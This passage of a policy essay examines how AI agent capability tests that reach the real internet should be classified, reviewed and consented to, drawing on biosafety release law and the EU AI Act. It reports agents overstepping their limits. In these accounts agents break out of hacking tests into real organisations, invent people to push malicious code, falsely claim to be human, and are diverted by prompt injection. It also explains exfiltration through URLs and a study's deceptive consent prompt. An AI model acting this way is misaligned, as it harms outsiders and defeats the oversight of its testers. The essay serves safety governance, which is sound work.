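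Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested a more ordinary skill, running a shop. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small one in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent was told to make a profit on products bought from wholesalers. Willison reports in *Project Vend* that it could search the web, take notes and talk to customers through Slack, the company's chat system.

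The agent also had an email tool, but it could not send real email. Andon Labs, the testing company that helped run the shop, played the wholesaler without telling the agent. This makes the first phase a confined test. The agent did many foolish things, such as claiming to be a human wearing a blue blazer and letting Anthropic employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, but the people who dealt with it knew it was an AI. With a working email account, it could have sent similarly false or foolish messages to a real supplier, as agents in AI Village, a public experiment, have done to strangers.

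The second phase is harder to classify. Anthropic installed newer models and added an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash. The Decoder describes a diagram that connects the system to wholesalers as well as to Andon Labs. If the agents wrote directly to real wholesalers who hadn't agreed to deal with an experiment, that part of the shop was a release, however small the orders were.

The classes don't show what a test leaves behind, which varies a good deal even within a class:

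| Test | What may remain after shutdown | Can the tester undo it? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed cyber range | Background programs and damage inside the range | Yes, by restoring the range | Contained |
| Range with a live, fetch-only download channel | Entries in the registry's logs | No, but they do little harm | Confined at best |
| Lookup tasks on live sites with an unrestricted browser | Log entries, and anything the agent writes despite its task | Only in part | Release |
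| ClawBench | Accounts, abandoned shopping carts and an invented customer's details | In part, with the sites' help | Release, though close to confined |
| Self-hosted copies of websites | Changes to a local database | Yes, from a saved copy | Contained |
| ARTEMIS | Test accounts and copied data | Mostly, with help from the university's IT staff | Confined |
| Project Vend, first phase | Unsold stock and lost money | Not the money | Confined |

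### A weak model with open internet access

AISI's July test was easy to classify as a release because AISI gave strong models the open internet with some safety filters disabled. Testing a weak model with the same connection also counts as a release under the rule. This seems excessive, because it is hard to imagine a model like Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite breaking into a company. It completed 3.3% of ClawBench's errands and ended 131 of its 153 runs by going idle.

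Weak agents can be a nuisance in ways that strong ones are not. When Gemini 3 Flash tried to set up a meeting on Doodle, it kept repeating the same kind of mistake and got the same error message in 125 of its 163 turns. The faulty commands never left the test software. If each one had submitted a contact form, someone would have received more than a hundred copies.

Weak agents may also be easy to hijack. A web page can contain text that an agent treats as instructions, an attack called prompt injection. Siddik cites a study in which such text diverted an agent based on GPT-4, now an old model, in roughly 24% of 1,054 cases. A stranger who plants the text can then use the agent's tools for purposes that would not have come from the tester or the model.

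Another problem with exempting weak models is that a capability test exists to find out whether a model is weak. The case for an exemption is much stronger when the model is already public and runs with its normal safeguards, since the test then adds little to what ordinary users do every day. That is a good reason for a very light review, but it doesn't change the test's class, because the agent can still write to anyone.

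### A strong model that may only read

If a very capable hacking agent can request any public page but cannot submit forms, log in or upload files, the test is less safe than it looks.

A badly built site may treat the text in a page request as a command. In the ARTEMIS study, a page on the university's site passed whatever users typed in its title field to a database. An attacker could obtain users' credentials by entering a fragment of database code, a technique called SQL injection. Attackers can often send such code in the address of an ordinary GET request. ARTEMIS failed to find the flaw by itself but succeeded when the researchers gave it detailed hints. Later models are far better at this work.

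Opening some links has an effect, such as confirming a subscription, and an agent can send information out by including it in the address it requests. If an agent knows this, restricting the type of request it can make does not limit it to reading.

A test that gives a strong model "read-only" access to the whole web therefore counts as a release. It would be confined if the agent received pages that another system had already saved and never contacted the sites itself, or if it could read only sites whose owners had agreed. A test of a weaker model with the same fetch-only browser might reasonably count as confined, because that model could do little with an address except open it. Since a model's capability can change the class of a test, testers can't assume that a classification made for an older model applies to a new one.

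### Thousands of harmless requests

Suppose a thousand runs of a browsing test all need information from one small website, perhaps a local museum's. Each agent reads some pages and leaves, so nobody would object to any single run.

In ClawBench, a typical run by Sonnet 4.6 lasted about ten minutes and sent about 710 requests, many of them to advertisers and other companies. If 350 requests per run reach the museum's site, a thousand runs send it 350,000. Spread over 48 hours, that is about two per second, which an ordinary site can probably handle. If the tester starts all the runs at once, the site receives nearly 600 per second for ten minutes and may well go down.

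Lin and colleagues warn that large network scans can disrupt critical services much as a deliberate attack that floods them with traffic does. A test can overload a museum's website even if nobody intends harm. The site recovers when the requests stop, but the museum may have lost a morning's ticket sales or face a larger hosting bill.

A tester who classifies each run separately will miss this, so R and its effects have to cover the whole test. NIH similarly requires stronger containment for industrial volumes of a virus than for a blood sample. How a benchmark distributes its tasks across sites also matters. WebVoyager averages about 43 tasks per site and Online-Mind2Web about two, though the number of repeats can easily outweigh this difference.

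No fixed number of requests marks the point at which reading a site becomes harmful. Zhang and colleagues tell researchers to avoid high-volume automated traffic but give no threshold, and no single figure would suit every site, because a search engine can handle far more traffic than the museum can. A tester can at least compare the planned traffic with what the site normally receives, or ask the owner.

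### Where the rule gives no clear answer

The definitions leave a gap between confined tests and releases. An agent may be able to reach only a fixed list of outsiders, none of whom has agreed to the test. The list limits which systems the agent can touch, so the test isn't quite a release, but it isn't confined by agreement either. The live download channel is one example, and a browsing test restricted to 15 large websites would be another. Calling such a test confined seems reasonable if the agent can only fetch what the sites offer to everyone. If it can write to them, release is the better label, because the list does little to protect the people on it. This is a judgement about fairness to outsiders and doesn't follow from the biosafety definitions.

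Some tests also change class partway through. In *ReplicatorBench* (2026), agents try to replicate published social science findings in a closed environment, except during one stage when they extract information and have internet access. As an optional check, a human supervisor can approve each command before it runs. The open stage is arguably confined with this check and a release without it. The closed stages that follow can count as contained if the tester cuts the connection, including for any program the agent left running. A tester who wants one label for the whole run has to use the label of its most open stage.

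The rule also covers only what the agent can do, but people can carry a dangerous result out of a contained test. ExploitGym tests whether agents can turn known flaws in software, including a browser engine and the Linux operating system, into working attacks. Even if the sandbox holds, the tester still has any attacks the agent produced, and these may work on other people's computers. Containment rules leave biologists with the same problem when a properly contained experiment yields instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous.

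## Who should review a test that counts as a release?

Under biosafety law, anyone who wants to release an organism must justify the release in writing, and someone else decides whether the justification is good enough. Organisations that test AI agents mostly do both themselves.

### How a biosafety review works

In the United States, review starts inside the institution. NIH's guidelines require each institution they cover to have an institutional biosafety committee of at least five people. At least two must represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. Researchers register their experiments with the committee, and members cannot help approve their own projects. Some low-risk experiments are exempt, others can begin as soon as researchers notify the committee, and riskier ones need its approval first.

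Such a committee knows the laboratory well, but it belongs to the institution whose work it judges. For a release, European law gives the decision to a public authority in the country where the release will happen. Under Part B of the European Union's release directive, the applicant begins with an environmental risk assessment, which covers direct and indirect effects, including delayed ones. The assessment has to be specific to the organism and the place, because a gene that has little effect in one field might spread to wild relatives growing beside another.

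The applicant sends the authority the assessment and a technical dossier. The dossier describes the staff and their training, the organism, the site, and how the organism and its surroundings are likely to affect each other. It also contains plans for monitoring, control, clean-up, waste and emergencies. Applicants can reuse data from someone else's application if the data are not confidential or the other applicant agrees in writing.

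The authority has 90 days to accept or reject the application. During that time it sends a summary to the European Commission, which forwards it to the other member states for comment. The authority, the Commission and the member states each have 30 days for their step, so if all of them use the full time, the last comments arrive on the day the decision is due. A review can easily take longer than 90 days, because the limit excludes time the authority spends waiting for more information, and a public consultation can add up to 30 days.

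Member states must consult the public on each proposed release and publish information about every release on their territory. According to the preamble to the European Union's directive, the authority should consent only once it is satisfied that the release will be safe. It can attach conditions to its consent.

The applicant's duties continue after approval. If the release changes in a way that could affect the risks, or if new information about them turns up, the applicant must immediately take protective measures, tell the authority and revise its precautions. The authority can then change the conditions or stop the release. When the release is over, the applicant reports any risks to health or the environment that the release revealed.

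Regulators can use two simpler procedures for familiar work. An authority may accept a single application for repeated releases of the same organism for the same purpose within a set period, even on different sites. Once regulators have enough experience with a type of organism in certain ecosystems, the EU can also approve a procedure with a shorter dossier. Both procedures avoid repeating the same analysis but still require written consent.

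### What an agent tester would have to write down

Most of the dossier is easy to adapt to an agent test. The last column below gives the entries for AISI's July test, written in hindsight.

| EU release application | File for an agent test | AISI's test in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and training | Who runs the test, who watches it and who can stop it | An evaluation team, with nobody watching the runs live |
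| The organism | The model, its best earlier results and the safeguards that are off | Seven models, tested with developers' hacking filters off |
| Site and conditions | Everything the agent can reach, including with its credentials | The open internet |
| Effects on the surroundings | The worst thing the agent could plausibly do there | Deceiving strangers and spreading malicious code |
| Monitoring plan | How the tester would notice a stray action, and how soon | General security monitoring, which took about three days |
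| Control, clean-up and emergency plans | How to stop every run, undo its effects and notify outsiders | A shutdown within an hour of the alert, then clean-up with GitHub |

A good starting point for the worst plausible action is the most the model has managed in earlier tests, aimed at the nearest real target. If a model has taken over a simulated company's network, the entry should be a break-in at a real company. This is the hardest entry to write honestly, because testers will be tempted to write what they expect the agent to do instead. Several of the 2026 incidents began with a stuck agent, so the tester should also show that the task can be solved within scope. AISI is now adding checks of this kind.

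Reviewers should probably spend more time on the monitoring plan than on the emergency stop. AISI's agents were active for two and a half to three and a half days before the alert, and staff then took about an hour to end all the runs. Ending the runs instantly would have shortened the episode by less than 2%. An automatic alert within an hour of the first stray action would have cut it to about two hours.

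The dossier for an agent test should also explain why a sealed test will not do, an entry with no counterpart in the biological dossier. A breeder has to plant a crop in a real field to find out how it copes there, and the directive's preamble treats release at the research stage as necessary in most cases. Agent testers more often have an alternative, such as a copied website or software downloaded in advance. They should name the measurement that a sealed test would get wrong and give some evidence that it would. Saying that an open test is more realistic isn't enough, because that is true of nearly every open test.

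Outsiders have so far had to ask for this sort of information after the damage was done. On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had reached the internet during one of Irregular's hacking exercises and used a security flaw to break into an unnamed organisation. Two days later the US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

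The senator asked who at Meta can approve running a model that refuses fewer hacking requests, and by what criteria. She asked whether the testers had followed Meta's procedures for approval and risk assessment, and whether anyone had known the task was solvable. She also asked which outside systems the model could plausibly have reached, whether staff had watched the test live, and how Meta notifies and helps organisations that its models break into.

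Meta had a month to reply. A tester with a review file could have answered most of these questions on the day of the disclosure, but not those about the incident itself, such as what the transcripts showed. Blunt Rochester also argued that Congress can't wait for a worse incident before setting federal standards for testing and containment.

Australia's *Securing AI testing environments* is the closest thing to official instructions for such a file. It recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise hacking tests, but those leaders typically run the organisation that wants the results.

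### AISI's decision to allow internet access

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and the tests would be realistic. AISI may well have been right to accept the risk with earlier models, but it kept relying on that judgement as the models improved.

If AISI had needed approval on the directive's terms, it would have had to go back to its reviewer at least twice. It would have needed a new decision when stronger models arrived, because each approval covers a particular organism. Then, four days before AISI's agents took their first stray action, OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in. This was new information about the risks of exactly this kind of test, so the directive would have required AISI to take precautions and tell its reviewer immediately.

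A reviewer would have found weak points in the file. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it had an alternative to the open internet. The need to download tools doesn't explain why agents had to be able to create accounts and write to strangers. Realism is a better argument, but the exercise was meant to compare two simulated networks, so AISI would have had to show that the comparison needed an open connection. A reviewer would probably also have noticed that the prompt gave no rules for using the open internet.

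A reviewer might well have approved the test. AISI had not anticipated behaviour this extensive or severe, and an outside expert in early July would have known about as much as AISI did. Open internet access and disabled filters were common in the field, so a panel drawn from it might have found them normal. Counting on reviewers to foresee more than testers do would be optimistic. The more dependable benefit of review is that approval for named models expires when the models change, so somebody has to review the test again.

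AISI now requires an active justification for internet access, which it used to grant by default in these tests. After the incident, it paused its highest-risk hacking tests, then tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that the institute could resume most of its evaluation work.

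### What the law already covers

Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, so the Act seems at first to cover a test like AISI's.

However, the Act defines the phrase more narrowly. The definition is in Article 3(57) of the current text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces with markup in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It covers temporary testing of an AI system "for its intended purpose", outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system conforms to the Act. A hacking test usually gives a general-purpose model a task that isn't part of the intended product.

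A court might still read the exception in Article 2(8) more broadly, since it presumably exists to protect people outside the laboratory. But losing the exemption would not by itself subject the test to review. Article 60, which sets out the approval procedure, applies only to "high-risk" systems, meaning those for certain sensitive uses, such as law enforcement and border control, or those covered by certain EU product laws. A general model in a hacking exercise is normally neither. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Capability tests of unreleased general models therefore appear to fall outside the Act's approval procedure on either reading.

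Article 2(6) separately exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that the exception for real-world testing applies to the exemption in Article 2(8), not to the one in Article 2(6). A model built purely for science could therefore go onto the open internet without the Act applying. But a commercial model doesn't qualify just because somebody uses it in a research project.

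The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, left this gap open. It extended Article 60 to systems covered by some product laws and added Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world tests of systems covered by other product laws. It also postponed most requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in technical standards as one reason for changing the Act. Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*.

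Article 60 would still be a decent template for agent tests. The developer submits a testing plan, and if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out. The test can last six months and be extended once for six more. Inspectors can visit unannounced. The developer must report serious incidents and either fix the problem or suspend the test, and is liable for any damage. Participants must normally give informed consent.

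Two of its features would cause trouble. It requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's decisions, which nobody can promise for an agent able to publish code or send email. It also treats an authority's silence as approval, which is risky for strong hacking agents because an overworked authority would be slowest with the hardest cases and would end up approving them by default.

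In the United States, some duties start before release, but none of those described here requires anyone outside the company to approve a test. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the duty to assess catastrophic risks from internal use could cover a developer's own capability tests if testing counts as internal use. But the state receives only quarterly summaries of these assessments, and a three-day test may end long before the summary arrives.

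The federal framework for government access to AI models is tied to their release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, partly because the Commerce Department used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Even on that view, the government is licensing the release of models, so a developer can run hacking tests months earlier without triggering the framework.

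The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary and applies to companies as a whole, so it isn't triggered by a test or a release. Six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could require outside approval of risky tests, and the auditors would be well placed to check whether a company had obtained it.

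### Candidates for the job

The developer knows the model best and can review a test fastest. But its staff want the results and are under pressure to release the model on time. At OpenAI, on-call staff saw no need to stop a test after the June security alert, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. A committee with outside members, like the ones NIH requires, would be a better reviewer and not much slower. It would still belong to the developer, so it seems better suited to confined tests than to releases.

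METR is the obvious candidate among independent evaluators. In May 2026 it published a report on 44 incidents in which agents from the big developers acted against their users' intentions. The report drew partly on confidential information from the companies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR called after the break-in for outside researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst incidents. It wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

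OpenAI has since announced a METR assessment of how its models behaved, and Anthropic has given METR transcripts and staff access for its four incidents. AISI planned an independent review by METR, but the two had not agreed on its scope when AISI published its incident report.

These reviews cover things that have already gone wrong, but METR now also has standing access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can insist on narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI reached agreements with METR and three other assessors that let it redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. People who already know a company's systems could probably read a test file in a day or two, since approving a test takes much less evidence than finding out why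 a model misbehaved.

METR's weakness is that it has no legal power over the companies it would review. They agreed to let it in and could presumably end the arrangement. METR also tests agents itself, so it might be lenient about practices it shares with the rest of a small field.

A government institute can draw on intelligence that private evaluators never see, which is one of AISI's own arguments for state testing. But AISI depends on companies' goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it cannot compel them to share their models. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly would not give AISI their new models, the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Companies that can refuse to work with an evaluator can also refuse to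 work with a reviewer that rejects their tests.

AISI doesn't appear to want compulsory powers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it accepts that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building their models, but says it is not seeking to mandate requirements.

Only a regulator could stop a test against the tester's wishes and punish someone for running one without approval. The EPA fined Advanced Genetic Sciences for its rooftop trial, whereas METR could only have written a critical report. But regulators would have to hire people who understand agents that hack, and developers want to hire the same people.

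A public evaluator shouldn't review its own tests either. In July, AISI designed the test, judged its risks, ran it, and then carried out the first investigation. The EU directive requires "any person" who wants to release an organism to apply for consent, and the *Heckler* ruling had already found a public agency's review of a release inadequate. AISI could send its files to METR or a sister institute abroad. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries.

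Splitting the job looks more workable than giving it all to one of these candidates. An independent evaluator would read the file and decide, and a regulator would receive a copy and could stop the test or penalise anyone who skipped the review. The evaluator would supply most of the speed and expertise, and the regulator's powers would prevent companies from treating the evaluator's decisions as advice.

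### Delay

If Irregular had to wait 90 days for approval before each two- or three-day test, developers would probably release models with less testing. That could easily cause more harm than the reviews would prevent.

Most tests would not need release-level review, however, because a sealed test is contained once somebody has checked its barrier. Irregular's tests were supposed to be sealed, and testers can check a barrier in minutes by trying a few outside connections from the agent's machine. They have a strong reason to do so when the alternative is weeks of review.

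This also shows that release-level review would have directly addressed little of the trouble in 2026. Of the incidents described earlier, only AISI's involved a deliberate decision to give agents internet access. The developers whose models strayed during Irregular's tests, including Meta, would not have applied for approval, because those tests were supposed to have no outside connection. In their case, the rule that an unchecked barrier counts as no barrier would have helped.

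For tests that do need an open connection, a reviewer could give standing approval to a class of them, much as the directive allows one application for repeated releases. If a review takes 30 days and the tester runs 20 batches of tests during a six-month approval, the review averages a day and a half per batch, with all of the waiting before the first batch. The approval would list the tools, what the models could reach and how they would be monitored. It would also limit how capable the models could be, and a model above that limit would need a new decision.

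Standing approval risks repeating one mistake across a whole class of tests. Irregular used the same faulty scenario for several developers, and the developers' agents targeted the same real company. A reviewer who missed the problem in the first file would have approved the scenario for every developer. Standing approval should therefore require the tester to recheck the connections and target names before every batch.

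Defenders of review might add that accidents also delay testing. About nine weeks passed between AISI's incident on 28 July and the announcement that most of its testing could resume. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests while it looked for incidents of its own.

Saving time is only a limited argument for review. If a quick review takes three days and an accident delays work by 65 days, review saves time overall only if it prevents an accident in more than about one test in 22. Testers who run open tests carefully may well have fewer accidents than that even without review. The main reason to review their tests therefore has to be the harm to outsiders, who gain nothing from a faster schedule.

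### Secrecy

The kind of public consultation that the EU directive requires for a field trial would be hard to hold for most of these tests. A review file would describe an unreleased product and, in a hacking test, perhaps working methods of attack. Publishing the file in advance could also spoil the test, since an agent with internet access might find it and learn what its examiners were looking for.

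The file could stay confidential if the tester published a summary afterwards. The directive already requires a summary in each dossier, and authorities publish some information about every release. A register of open agent tests could list the dates, the kind of access, the safeguards that were off and any contact with outsiders, without revealing how the model solved its tasks. Website owners could then check strange traffic in their logs against the register. Hugging Face learned whose agents had broken into its systems only a week after the intrusion ended.

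Publishing afterwards doesn't give outsiders a chance to object beforehand, which is the point of a consultation. Biosafety committees partly make up for this by including members who represent the surrounding community. A panel for agent tests could include someone who maintains open-source software or runs a small company's website, to read the confidential file with others in the same position in mind.

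## Whose consent does such a test need?

A reviewer can find the risk of a test acceptable even though nobody has asked the people who bear it. Whether they have agreed is often unclear, partly because people use "consent" for at least four things:

- *Authorisation* is a system owner's permission to access the system.
- *Informed consent* is a person's agreement to take part in research, given after someone has explained what it involves.
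- *Community agreement* is a group's decision, by vote or through its leaders, to accept something that will affect all its members.
- *Notice with an opt-out* means telling people about an activity and leaving out anyone who objects.

A test can have one party's consent and still need another's. The university in the ARTEMIS study could authorise attacks on its own mail server, but it couldn't consent on behalf of a stranger who received a forged email from that server.

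### Permission from an owner

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the second part narrowly. A police officer who took money to look up a licence plate had broken his department's rules but not this law, because he was entitled to use the database.

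Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised if the person neither controls access to the system nor has the consent of someone who does. The basic offence also requires that the person knew the access was unauthorised.

Liability under both laws depends on what a person intended or knew. A tester who believed a sandbox was sealed didn't mean to access anyone's computer, so prosecutors would probably struggle to bring charges over the tests Irregular ran. The laws are more useful for working out whose permission a planned test needs.

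Even professionals can misjudge whose consent they need. In September 2019, police in Iowa arrested two penetration testers from the security firm Coalfire inside a county courthouse. The state's court administration had hired them to test the building's security, but the county owned the building and hadn't agreed. Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2020. The same confusion can easily arise online, where a company may own an application but rent the servers it runs on.

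Bug bounties come closest to standing consent. A company lists systems that anyone may probe for flaws, and pays for useful reports. Many programmes include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. An agent could be tested on such systems without a separate agreement if the rules allow automated tools. But the promise covers only that company's systems, and programmes commonly forbid reading customers' data or deceiving staff.

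The company also expects to hear about the flaws, so a tester who wanted only a score, and never read the findings or passed them on, would be accepting the invitation without giving anything back. Such a test would also fit poorly under the US Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers, which protects work meant to find or fix flaws and designed to avoid harm. Nor does the policy stop an owner from suing.

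### Agreement from a person

Normally, only the person concerned can give informed consent. In the United States, the Common Rule governs human-subjects research conducted or funded by most federal agencies. It lets an ethics board waive consent if the risk is minimal, the research couldn't practicably go ahead otherwise, and the waiver wouldn't harm the subjects' rights or welfare. The rule therefore allows some deception, but where appropriate, the researchers must explain the study to the subjects afterwards.

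The rules for research on human subjects leave two large gaps for agent tests. They generally don't cover a company that tests its own model with its own money. They also define a human subject as someone *about* whom a researcher obtains information, whereas a capability test gathers information about a model. An ethics board could therefore decide that a test of whether an agent can fool a stranger has no human subjects, even if the stranger is fooled.

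Article 61 of the EU's AI Act protects people who take part in real-world tests. Before they agree, they must be told the test's purpose, conditions, duration and possible inconvenience, and how to ask for the system's output to be reversed or disregarded. They can leave at any time without giving a reason. The article applies only to tests under Article 60, so it doesn't cover most capability tests. It is still a good standard to borrow, because people can't leave a test they don't know is happening.

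### Notice and opting out

Researchers who measure the internet often can't get everyone's consent first. The *Menlo Report*, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapted the ethics of medical research to computing with this problem in mind. It asks researchers to consider people a study may affect even if they are not its subjects.

Internet-wide scanning shows how notice can work. ZMap, a program that University of Michigan researchers released in 2013, can probe nearly every public IPv4 address in under 45 minutes. Its makers recommended putting a web page on the scanning machine to explain the project, offering a simple way to opt out, and scanning no more often than the research needs. After about 200 scans, the opt-out requests they had received covered roughly 0.1% of addresses. That rate is low, but most owners probably never noticed the scans, so their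 silence is very weak evidence of consent.

Giving notice works when a test does almost no harm before the owner of the system it contacts can object. For example, an agent that looks things up on public websites could identify itself in its requests and link to a page about the test. Notice doesn't work for unsolicited messages, because the recipient can opt out only after receiving one.

### Agreement from a community

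Biologists have a harder version of this problem, because an organism that moves around can't be kept away from people who haven't signed a consent form.

In July 1986, the Wistar Institute, a research centre in Philadelphia, and the Pan American Health Organization tested a live rabies vaccine on cattle in Azul, Argentina. The vaccine was a modified form of vaccinia, the virus used in smallpox vaccine. Researchers gave it to 20 cows and kept 20 others alongside them to see whether the virus would spread. Nobody had asked the Argentine government for permission, though it had no rules on modified organisms at the time, and the workers who looked after the cows reportedly didn't know what they were handling.

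The government stopped the trial when it found out that September. Argentine officials said blood tests suggested that some workers had been infected, which Wistar disputed. The tests would have been hard to interpret because people vaccinated against smallpox can carry the same antibodies. The vaccine turned out well, and governments in Europe and North America later put it in bait for wild animals, but that doesn't mean the workers had agreed. The Pan American Health Organization ran the research station, so it could give permission only for the use of the station and the cows.

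The biotechnology company Oxitec wanted to release modified male mosquitoes, whose offspring would die young, in Key Haven, a suburb near Key West in the Florida Keys. In two non-binding votes in November 2016, about 58% of voters across Monroe County supported a trial, while about 65% of those in Key Haven opposed one. Both votes were democratic, so whether residents had consented depended on which area's vote counted.

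The local mosquito control board decided to look for a site elsewhere in the county. It approved a trial of a newer strain in 2020, and Oxitec began releases in spring 2021 from boxes on the land of people who had volunteered to host them. The volunteers' permission covered only the boxes, and the board was accountable for the mosquitoes that spread to their neighbours.

The research consortium Target Malaria spent years holding meetings in the village of Bana, Burkina Faso, before it released several thousand sterile, genetically modified male mosquitoes there in July 2019. It asked the village as a group to agree to the release, and it asked for individual consent from people who took part in particular research activities, such as mosquito collection in their homes. The national biosafety agency had also approved the release.

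This process was much more careful than the one in Azul, but it didn't settle the matter for good. On 11 August 2025, the project released another modified strain in a second village, Souroukoudingan. Later that month, the government ordered the project to stop all work in the country and had its mosquitoes destroyed. Target Malaria maintained that it had followed national law. Civil society groups had campaigned against the project, and the two villages that agreed to it evidently couldn't consent for everyone else in Burkina Faso.

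Stopping was at least possible, because neither strain had a gene drive and both should have died out. For a community to be able to withdraw its consent, somebody must still be able to end the test it agreed to.

### Flawed patches for Linux

Online communities have boundaries and leaders of a sort, such as the maintainers of an open-source project or the moderators of a forum. Researchers have sometimes bypassed these leaders.

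In August 2020, two researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip a security flaw into Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, by hiding it in a small, apparently helpful correction called a patch. They sent five patches from two anonymous Gmail accounts. According to IEEE S&P (2021), the computer security conference that had accepted their paper, one patch was unrelated to the study, one was valid and went into Linux, and three were faulty. Linux developers rejected the three faulty ones, though not necessarily because they had spotted the planted flaws.

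The University of Minnesota researchers explained in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that they hadn't asked permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout. This is the usual argument for covert tests, and it has some merit, since a guard who knows the date of a drill will be unusually alert.

Approval from an ethics board didn't help. The researchers consulted their university's board only after the conference had accepted the paper and critics had complained, and the board decided that the study wasn't human-subjects research. IEEE S&P later found that the board had received too little detail. But the decision wasn't unusual, since universities generally don't regard computer science experiments as subject to such boards, according to Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting*.

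Members of the conference's committee disagreed about whether the developers were human subjects. But they had no doubt that the study had violated the autonomy of people it affected, and they thought a simulated open-source project would have produced equal or better science with much less potential for harm. The researchers withdrew the paper in 2021.

By then the damage had spread beyond three bad patches. Linux developers no longer trusted the university's other work, so they began reverting and re-examining 190 more of its patches, which the researchers said they had submitted in good faith. LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* describes a review of all known earlier contributions from the university's authors. One developer, Machek (2021), asked whether the community also owed the university an apology for calling those contributions malicious.

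The Linux kernel documentation has since added *Researcher Guidelines*, under which developers consent to receive patches sent in good faith, but not deliberately flawed patches or misleading contributions to discussions. Experiments on developers need their explicit agreement and full disclosure. An agent that sends an honest fix is therefore using the project more or less as its owners intend. The agent that invented people to push malicious code in AISI's test would have broken these rules with its first message.

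A tester can get consent and still avoid most of the problem of forewarning. Maintainers could volunteer to receive a few test patches at unknown times during the next year. If a volunteer reviews 500 patches in that time and three are tests, suspecting every patch would be exhausting, and the volunteer would probably soon return to normal habits. Read strictly, the guidelines' demand for full disclosure might rule out even this, so the community would have to agree to the method. The volunteers might also be more careful than other maintainers, but that bias seems minor compared with having to recheck 190 patches.

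### Persuasion on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich did a similar test on ordinary people. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used accounts run largely by AI to argue with members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Members award a mark called a delta to replies they find convincing.

The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply. Some used only the member's post. Some also used the member's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI model had guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. The rest came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded those that had been deleted, which left 478.

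The personalised replies won deltas 18% of the time, the ones based only on the post 17%, and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with about 3% for human comments. The test showed a real and rather worrying ability, although the exact figures are less certain because more than half of the posts were lost. Profiling people, the most intrusive part of the design, brought hardly any benefit.

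A researcher read every AI-generated comment before it was posted on Reddit and looked for anything harmful. Even so, accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Human review is a useful control, but these reviewers wanted the data, and they evidently had a different idea of harm from the people who read the comments.

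According to the summary, the university's ethics committee had approved the study. But in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university spokesperson said the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding, and the researchers broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, arguing that the subject was important enough to justify it.

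In one prompt, the researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users had "provided informed consent", so it needn't worry about ethics or privacy. If the model would otherwise have objected, this prompt prevented the only challenge over consent in the experiment.

The forum's members had, in a sense, asked to be persuaded, so the case for implied consent is stronger here than in most tests. But they had asked other people, under rules that excluded AI. The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without contacting anyone.

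The lead researcher received a formal warning, Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. The ethics committee now intends to coordinate with online communities before such experiments. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), bioethicist Samia Hurst stressed that taking part in a study is a service, so participants need to know the risks even when they are low.

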